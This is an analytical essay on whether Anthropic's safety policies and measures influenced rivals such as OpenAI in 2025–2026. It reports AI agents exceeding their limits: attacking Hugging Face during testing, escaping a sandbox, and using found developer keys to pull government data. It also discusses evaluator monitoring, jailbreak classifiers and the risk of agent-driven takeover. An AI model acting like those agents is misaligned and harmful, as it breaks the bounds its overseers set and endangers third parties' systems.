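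They also see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious and might have led governments to act. They don't expect the same effect from a report that describes the risk as unacceptable while defending a release. They list commitments that Anthropic could easily have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for the most capable releases. The collective action problem does not explain why Anthropic left these out, since neither would have made it lose the race.

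Karnofsky described the biggest change as a move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. The critics object to the word "implied," and Karnofsky has accepted that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. The footnote made the old promise conditional, but the summary left the condition out, so Anthropic should have expected people to remember the promise without it.

The charge returned in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the RSP rewrite in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine better, but he defended the new RSP as necessary for flexibility. He also listed choices that had been expensive for Anthropic, including its strict filtering of biological questions and its delay of a model called Mythos.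 Those choices are a better defence than the appeal to flexibility, since a promise to pause was valuable only because it took some flexibility away.

Anthropic could still pause after dropping the promise. In April 2026, it clarified that it could do so whenever it thought this appropriate. Nine months after the rewrite, it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). But outsiders can no longer say in advance when Anthropic should pause, so they cannot easily tell when it has failed to.

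### Three promises tied to competitors

An appendix to the new policy contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do, and these are most of what remains of the old pause commitment. Anthropic admits that they are "necessarily high-level and limited," and that it will often lack the information to know whether one applies. Anthropic alone judges whether a condition has been met, and its Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy.

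The first two depend on the term "highly capable," which Anthropic uses for a model that it concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Under the July 2026 version, models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has caused a "dramatic acceleration" in progress, which Anthropic defines as two years of normal progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithms would each normally improve threefold in a year, the normal gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

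Anthropic rewrote this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version excludes a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much, so overall progress stays constant. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and constant progress would not qualify. But under this version, the company could depend heavily on AI to do its research without crossing the threshold.

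Anthropic has promised that if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it were four months ahead and needed a year to build the safeguards, it would wait less than four months and could then continue without them. For the promise to apply, Anthropic would also need clear evidence about projects that competitors keep secret.

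Half of this condition may now hold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the automated research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said, though with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the rate of progress can cross the threshold without any particular model doing so, but they leave it unclear whether Anthropic is about to have a "highly capable" model.

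The judgment was close for months. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner cites METR's calculation that figures in the private version of the report implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, compared with the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed it.

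Anthropic's announcement in November counts in favour of the rewritten policy. Williams and Freund had argued that the old policy discouraged the company from admitting that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. Under the new policy, such an admission mostly triggers research, monitoring and reports, and Anthropic made one. But it did so in a prospectus, and companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, so the new policy may not be the only reason for the admission.

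Anthropic's second commitment applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic promises to match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and to delay its own work if necessary.

The condition is hard to satisfy because every such competitor must meet the standard. If five competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting it, the chance that all five did would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them. A single company that is careless or reveals nothing would be enough to release Anthropic from the commitment.

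If every company made this promise, they could all keep it while none of them had strong safeguards, because the condition would never be met. In the assurance game, where each company wants to pause if the other does, a promise like this helps keep a joint pause going but does not start one. For a pause to start, one company has to go first, or an outside body has to check all the companies at once.

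The third commitment applies to any single competitor and does not require a highly capable model. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match that safeguard. It will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

This condition could plausibly be met at any time. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks every token, or small piece of text, that its most capable models process in certain uses. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing required, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic would have to decide whether this is a significant improvement on its own monitoring, and if it is, Anthropic would only have to try to match it. Williams and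 Freund like Anthropic's commitment and encourage other companies to copy it. The commitment is the closest any company has come to writing the race to the top into its rules, but it covers the safeguards that companies would find easiest to match anyway.

Secrecy weakens all three commitments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. That may well have been sensible, but a competitor with a promise like Anthropic's would need this kind of information to know whether its own conditions had been met.

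### What rivals changed afterwards

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency. The concern was reasonable, because many of those companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy. OpenAI is the best test of it, because it had a similar policy and competes most directly with Anthropic.

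OpenAI did not announce a retreat that spring. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for Californian and European law in May, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. In August it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and gave two reasons, neither related to Anthropic's change of policy. Its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same explanation.

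Astra also tested OpenAI's 2025 promise to "halt further development" if a model reached the Critical level, until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Constantin reports that the company paused work on Astra, stopped about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) meant to prepare models for release, and put its largest training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical and described the stronger safeguards planned for its release.

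This is the clearest case of a frontier developer doing roughly what its framework required at a threshold. OpenAI did so while Anthropic and others were competing hard, and it could have rewritten the rule first. One would not have expected this from Habryka's account. But the interruption lasted weeks rather than months, and OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. The breach had also given it strong reasons to stop and check its security, whatever its framework required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presents the breach and the evidence about Astra together, so it is hard to tell how much the promise contributed to the interruption.

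There were also signs of weakening. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. The rewritten framework will be better evidence than either claim. If OpenAI keeps a duty to halt at the Critical level now that it has experienced what that duty involves, that would be strong evidence against the idea that companies keep such promises only until they have to act on them.

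The evidence about other companies is thinner. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks ahead of the legal deadlines, which does not look like the general retreat that Williams and Freund feared. But a fuller framework isn't necessarily stricter, since a company can describe its tests in detail and promise little about how it will act on the results. The Future of Life Institute did not list Microsoft among the companies with updated frameworks.

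Anthropic's new transparency practices have not clearly spread either. The company published a Risk Report with its new policy in February 2026 and another in August. Early in the year, Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covered some of the same topics, describing the company's safeguards from research through internal use to public release. But it was a single post, not a regular report with an overall judgment of risk. By then, the Hugging Face breach and laws in California and Europe requiring more disclosure had also given OpenAI its own reasons to explain itself.

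## Whether rivals matched safeguards, restricted releases and outside evaluators

Besides making written promises, Anthropic has taken some safety measures that meant spending money, losing sales or giving up secrecy while it kept building models. Each time, OpenAI did something similar within about two months.

| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards against biological weapons | 22 May 2025, with Claude Opus 4 | 17 July 2025, with ChatGPT Agent | Eight weeks |
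| Restricted release of models skilled at hacking | 7 April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026, with GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber | A few weeks |
| Outside evaluators working inside the company | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 | One month |

These gaps are almost too short for OpenAI to have copied Anthropic, because a company needs time to notice a rival's safeguard, decide to copy it, build it and test it. OpenAI either reacted very quickly or had often started work before Anthropic announced its own safeguard.

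### Safeguards against biological weapons

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. At the time, Anthropic had not determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need them, but its policy called for them unless the company had established that a model was far enough below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing while its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was still below the threshold, because it expected that a model released soon afterwards might reach it.

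The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers that Anthropic trained on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic designed them to block universal jailbreaks, which work on many questions and could take an attacker through a whole project. It did not try to stop the model from giving single facts that anyone can look up, such as sarin's chemical formula. When Anthropic finds a new jailbreak, it can generate variations on it and train a new classifier to recognize them.

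Anthropic described the extra computing as moderate and said the classifiers might sometimes block legitimate questions. In an earlier test version, its researchers had found that the classifiers required 23.7 percent more computing and raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. At that rate, a company handling a billion ordinary requests a month would refuse 3.8 million more of them.

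ASL-3 also covers theft of the model's weights. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access. It began limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, a limit gives the security team time to notice a theft. For example, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but it would take more than nine days at 10 megabits per second.

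Eight weeks later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, as High risk in biology under its Preparedness Framework and switched on the matching safeguards. Like Anthropic, it called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning level for help with such weapons.

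Anthropic may not have gone first, though. OpenAI put a monitor for biological and chemical danger on its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, five weeks before Anthropic activated ASL-3. Anthropic had published classifier research that January, so OpenAI may have learned from it. But companies had long used classifiers to screen for other harmful content, and OpenAI's engineers could easily have thought of using them here.

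The best explanation other than imitation is that both companies' models got better at biology at about the same speed. Each company tested for this danger, had a framework that called for safeguards at a threshold, and found in mid-2025 that it could not rule out that its model had reached that threshold. In that case, OpenAI would have acted in July even if Anthropic had done nothing in May, and Anthropic's influence would be limited to whatever it contributed to OpenAI's earlier decision to have a framework.

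Anthropic may also have made the safeguard easier for others to adopt by publishing a detailed report, which it hoped companies attempting similar protections would use. This fits Holden Karnofsky's idea that a safety measure spreads once one company has made it practical, even if rivals feel no pressure to adopt it. But the safeguard is not equally practical for every company. A company that runs its models on its own servers can add a classifier, but one that publishes its weights cannot make users keep it. Such a company has to make the model itself less dangerous, as the Chinese company Moonshot tried to do in 2026 by removing hacking material from its training data.

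We know much less about whether rivals matched the security controls. Users can see when a model refuses a question, but not how fast data can leave a data centre. If companies mostly match what outsiders can see, one would expect them to fall behind on protecting model weights, but there is little public evidence either way.

### Models skilled at hacking

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Organizations that maintain important software could then repair it before attackers had similar tools.

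Mythos was a general-purpose model, so customers who wanted it for ordinary programming or research also had to wait. Dario Amodei later listed the delay among the choices that had been expensive for Anthropic. The company widened access in June, about two months after the restricted release. The sacrifice may have been smaller than it looked, because a restricted release also attracts publicity, and a company short of computing power might not have been able to serve every customer anyway.

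OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber and then GPT-5.5-Cyber in the weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. But it had started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February, two months before the announcement. The programme lets security specialists who verify their identity make fuller use of the models' hacking abilities. OpenAI therefore already had a way of deciding whom to trust with such a model, and could not have copied that idea from Anthropic's announcement.

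Sam Altman had also criticized Anthropic's approach, which suggests that OpenAI was not acting out of admiration. But his criticism is weaker evidence against copying than the February programme, because a chief executive can criticize a competitor's policy and still adopt a similar one when customers or officials ask for it.

The companies also restricted different kinds of model. OpenAI's Cyber models were versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 that refused fewer requests from security specialists, and the public could use the ordinary versions. Anthropic withheld the general-purpose model. To match that, OpenAI would have had to withhold GPT-5.5 itself and lose the sales.

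Whether rivals match a restriction like this matters more than whether they match a classifier. Suppose defenders need three months to repair most of the flaws a new model can find. If Anthropic withholds its model for three months but a rival releases an equally capable one after one month, attackers get the capability two months early. During those two months, Anthropic loses sales and protects hardly anyone. The defenders' head start lasts only until the first company with a comparable model releases it openly. This helps explain why Amodei thinks good practice works better for the company in the lead, since for a while no rival has a comparable model to release.

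The most plausible explanation is that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models that could find serious flaws, and neither wanted the blame for a wave of attacks. Anthropic probably still had some effect, because after April any company planning to release a comparable model to everyone would have had to explain why it thought Anthropic's caution was unnecessary.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

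Anthropic's influence on OpenAI is easiest to see in embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but do not belong to it. In his September 2026 essay on pacing, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

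On 12 September, Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes it as a response to Anthropic's. That is very likely right, since it came less than two weeks after Amodei's and promised the same "employee-like" access. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that details had also emerged by then of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and that the public was worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

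#### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic carried out its pledge first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, desks, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Sizov's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

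Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data, privileged legal material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. Anthropic decides what falls into these categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

These terms are a real change from the arrangement under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked their review entirely, though it asked for no redactions.

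Deeper access made publication harder, as Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November assessment showed. The assessment described Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information, which is broader than the narrow categories in the October announcement. METR kept the right to say when redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where they have to rely on METR's judgment.

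#### What OpenAI gave its four assessors

Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI set out what it wanted from outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas and seven principles, including time for it to fix problems before assessors publish them. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which all test or study AI models, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

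The terms of outside evaluations vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project on whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. The table compares these two projects with METR's work at Anthropic.

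| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | Freely only with employees OpenAI has approved | No general right announced |
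| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's first project at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they train, and reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

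The rules about employees are probably the most important difference. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. At Anthropic, METR could report the outage unless it fell into a category that Anthropic can redact. At OpenAI, Apollo would have to find a record of the outage or ask the company to confirm it before reporting it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not the outage. An engineer might also hesitate to mention the outage with OpenAI representatives in the room.

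Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees. She also complained that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

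Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. But it can publicly report which access requests OpenAI turned down, and it will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It also intends to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment, so OpenAI could still keep Altman's promise, though it had not done so by the end of November.

#### What the arrangements cost

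Anthropic and OpenAI spend little on outside evaluators by their own standards. Anthropic provides desks and laptops, and OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing but not its staff. The greater risk for both companies is that outsiders may find something embarrassing or reveal something useful to competitors. NPR reports that METR's November assessment of Anthropic increased concern about AI being used to build more powerful AI, and that some people responded by calling for new regulation.

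Anthropic can also dismiss its outside evaluators. Gyges argues that the company could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR's staff are too close to the people they are checking. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Anthropic likens the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot tell its examiners to leave. These problems weaken the evaluators as a check on Anthropic, though they do not affect whether OpenAI followed Anthropic's example.

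#### Other reasons OpenAI might have acted

OpenAI has supported independent tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. All four companies had therefore accepted some form of outside evaluation about seven months before Amodei's pledge. As with the safety frameworks, METR may have done as much to spread the practice as any company did.

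The Hugging Face attack gave companies a reason to expand outside evaluation, whatever Anthropic did. Evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Any company that accepted this argument would want outsiders to examine training.

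Companies also faced political pressure in the same direction. EconoTimes reported that the House science committee met with Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face on 15 September to discuss incidents in which companies had lost control of AI. Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

OpenAI's programme is narrow, which helps separate these explanations. Matching Anthropic would have required OpenAI to give its evaluators something like an employee's access, while the Accord only required it to work with independent evaluators. The programme it announced in November is closer to what the Accord required, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. Altman seems to have matched Anthropic's promise in September, and his company then did roughly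 what it had promised the government.

That may be too harsh on OpenAI. Mowshowitz also notes that nobody forced the company to do this, and he considers the assessors credible and their investigations valuable. An agreement with METR to search for failures in the company's largest training run is more than a company would offer if it only wanted to say that it had evaluators. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such programmes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings too little weight.

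### Why OpenAI moved so quickly

All of these measures let companies keep training and selling models, and outsiders could see at least part of each one. OpenAI also had evidence of the relevant danger in its own models, from its biology tests, its models' hacking skills, and the attack on Hugging Face. Any of these three features could explain the short gaps, but every case has all three, so the cases alone cannot show which mattered most.

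Practices that spread slowly are more informative. Most companies left risk committees and internal audits out of their 2025 frameworks, which suggests that low cost alone does not make a practice spread.

It is harder to explain why no rival has clearly matched Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are public and don't stop a company from building anything. One possible reason is that Anthropic introduced them months before the Hugging Face attack. Another is that they require a company to state publicly how dangerous it thinks its products are, which its lawyers may object to.

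These comparisons suggest that companies respond more to danger in their own models than to a rival's example, but the comparisons involve only a handful of practices and mostly two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. These two build similar models at similar times, so they tend to discover the same dangers within weeks of each other and would often act at about the same time even if neither influenced the other.

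A company whose models are further behind Anthropic's, say by six months, would be a better test. If it adopts safeguards only because of what it finds in its own models, it should do so about six months after Anthropic. If it is worried about losing recruits or customers, it should act sooner, before its models need the safeguards. Altman's September pledge partly fits this pattern, since he made it within days of Amodei's, far too soon for OpenAI's models to have changed much. The Hugging Face attack had shown him the danger weeks earlier, but he promised employee-like access only after Amodei did.

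## Whether rivals slowed down together in late 2026

Classifiers, restricted releases and outside evaluators all leave a company free to train stronger models as fast as it can. A treaty to limit AI would probably require companies to train those models more slowly, which is harder. In the second half of 2026, the leaders of several American AI companies said they wanted slower training. By early December, two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had held back some training. OpenAI did so after its own agents misbehaved, while no incident forced Anthropic to.

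### The July letter and the September endorsements

Employees of the leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, and the number later rose to 1,171. The senior signatories listed in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) include Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

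The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so someone who thought the current pace was fine could sign, and signing committed no company to anything. But the letter showed that people near the top of Meta and Google wanted the option of slowing down, which is some evidence against the idea that only Anthropic's circle worries about the pace.

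Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow how fast they improve their models. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI might go wrong. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, the models were worth studying, and he believed an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

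In September, Anthropic committed itself to only one of Amodei's three steps, the embedded evaluators, and it offered this outside scrutiny unconditionally. Limits on speed were part of the next step, coordination among companies in democratic countries, so Anthropic offered to slow down only as part of a joint arrangement. Amodei warned that some useful forms of this coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also explained that pacing did not mean halting training.

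Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that other leaders responded within hours of Amodei publishing his essay at 10 a.m. US Eastern time. At 11 a.m., Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Musk's reply was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

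These men were clearly responding to Amodei, since they named him. But none of them said how much slower his own company would go, or when. A company gives up almost nothing by agreeing that everyone should slow down if it expects to do so only when its rivals have to as well.

Public endorsements of a pause can still be useful if the companies are in an assurance game, where each would pause if it trusted the others to do the same. Three such endorsements should make everyone think others are more likely to join. They are much less useful if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a leader who intends to keep racing also gains by encouraging competitors to stop.

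#### The politics of that month

All four companies also faced the same political pressure. The midterm elections were less than eight weeks away, data centres were unpopular, and members of Congress were urging the Speaker to keep the House in session to act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

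Altman had started talking this way before the essay was published. He told *Fortune* the previous day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do that work better as a private company. The attack on Hugging Face had embarrassed OpenAI in particular, so he had his own reasons to sound cautious.

Accidents and politics most likely made the leaders willing to endorse a slowdown, and Amodei's essay gave them something to endorse. Without the essay, they are unlikely to have said nearly the same thing on the same Saturday, though they might well have said something similar later that autumn.

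### OpenAI stopped training first

OpenAI had already halted some of its training once before Amodei's essay. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates that halt to July, after the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported it on 18 August, more than three weeks before the essay.

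OpenAI paused training again in late September, about two weeks after Altman's endorsement. Its agents had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed testing environment, the previous weekend. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI had upgraded its security after the Hugging Face attack, but that the upgrades were insufficient.

On Friday 25 September, OpenAI also disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one, agents found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education, which turned out to be public. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. A few hours later, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. It said it would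 resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

OpenAI paused after a security failure in July, before it had endorsed an essay on pacing, and again after another security failure in September, when it had just endorsed one. Since the company did much the same thing both times, the failures are probably enough to explain both pauses. The comparison isn't perfect, because politicians were watching more closely in September, and Altman would have looked foolish if he had endorsed pacing and then carried on.

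OpenAI later said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost," according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. That is easy to believe, since its rivals could keep training in the meantime. It is unclear how much OpenAI gave up, because it announced a condition for restarting rather than how long the pause would last.

A pause for repairs also differs from the pacing Amodei proposed, which was a lower speed in ordinary times. A company that stops to fix its sandbox can return to full speed once the repair is done, and may even work faster to catch up.

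### Trump, antitrust law and Sacks's challenge

A joint slowdown needed help from the US government, and President Donald Trump rejected the idea the same week OpenAI paused. He had just agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it was leading China.

On 29 September, the Trump administration offered AI companies the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI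 among the signatories and reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The accord is some evidence that companies respond mostly to governments. When the White House asked for audits and oversight, six companies signed the accord on the same day, including some that had shown little interest in Anthropic's example. The White House did not want a slowdown, and the companies did not agree to one, although the heads of four of them had just endorsed the idea.

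#### Why a joint slowdown is legally risky

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A company can decide on its own to delay training its next model, even if it hopes others will follow. But if two companies promise each other to delay, a court might treat the promise as an illegal agreement to restrict supply, even if their reasons are good.

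The kind of slowdown that is clearly legal may not work. In a prisoner's dilemma, the companies need an enforceable agreement, and that agreement is what exposes them to risk under antitrust law.

Six days after the endorsements, chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. That looks difficult to prove from the endorsements alone, since they contained no terms or promises. But even a weak lawsuit gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its executives from discussing with competitors the numbers and dates that an agreement to slow down needs.

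Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce in November, most of the antitrust experts who replied opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could help a good deal by telling companies which steps were legally safe, such as publishing measurements of their progress or separately adopting the same limit.

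Late on 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves voluntarily rather than wait for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (companies getting rules written in their own favour) "or an election-season psyop."

Sacks was right that the law does not stop a company from slowing down alone. But a refusal would not have proved what he said it would, because a company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown can still refuse to go first when doing so may leave it behind and achieve nothing. Accepting his dare would have been stronger evidence, since a company that slowed down alone would be hard to accuse of only wanting rules that bind its competitors.

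### What the companies released that autumn

Anthropic seems at first to have been waiting for others. In September, it published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it said it would expect these numbers to shift if companies coordinated on pacing. Presumably it expected them to shift less, or not at all, without coordination.

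Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's essay. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November that the model had scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record of 169. On 17 November, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer model had roughly tied with Anthropic's.

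The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gain would take a little over four months. Epoch found that Fable 5.2 was ahead of the earlier trend, so by this measure the frontier was moving faster two months after the endorsements than before them.

This does not prove bad faith, because a model released in November reflects training decisions its maker made months earlier. Amodei had also warned that progress would still seem fast under pacing, and OpenAI could have paused its newest training run while it finished and released an older model. But nobody could have told from the releases alone that the industry had decided to slow down.

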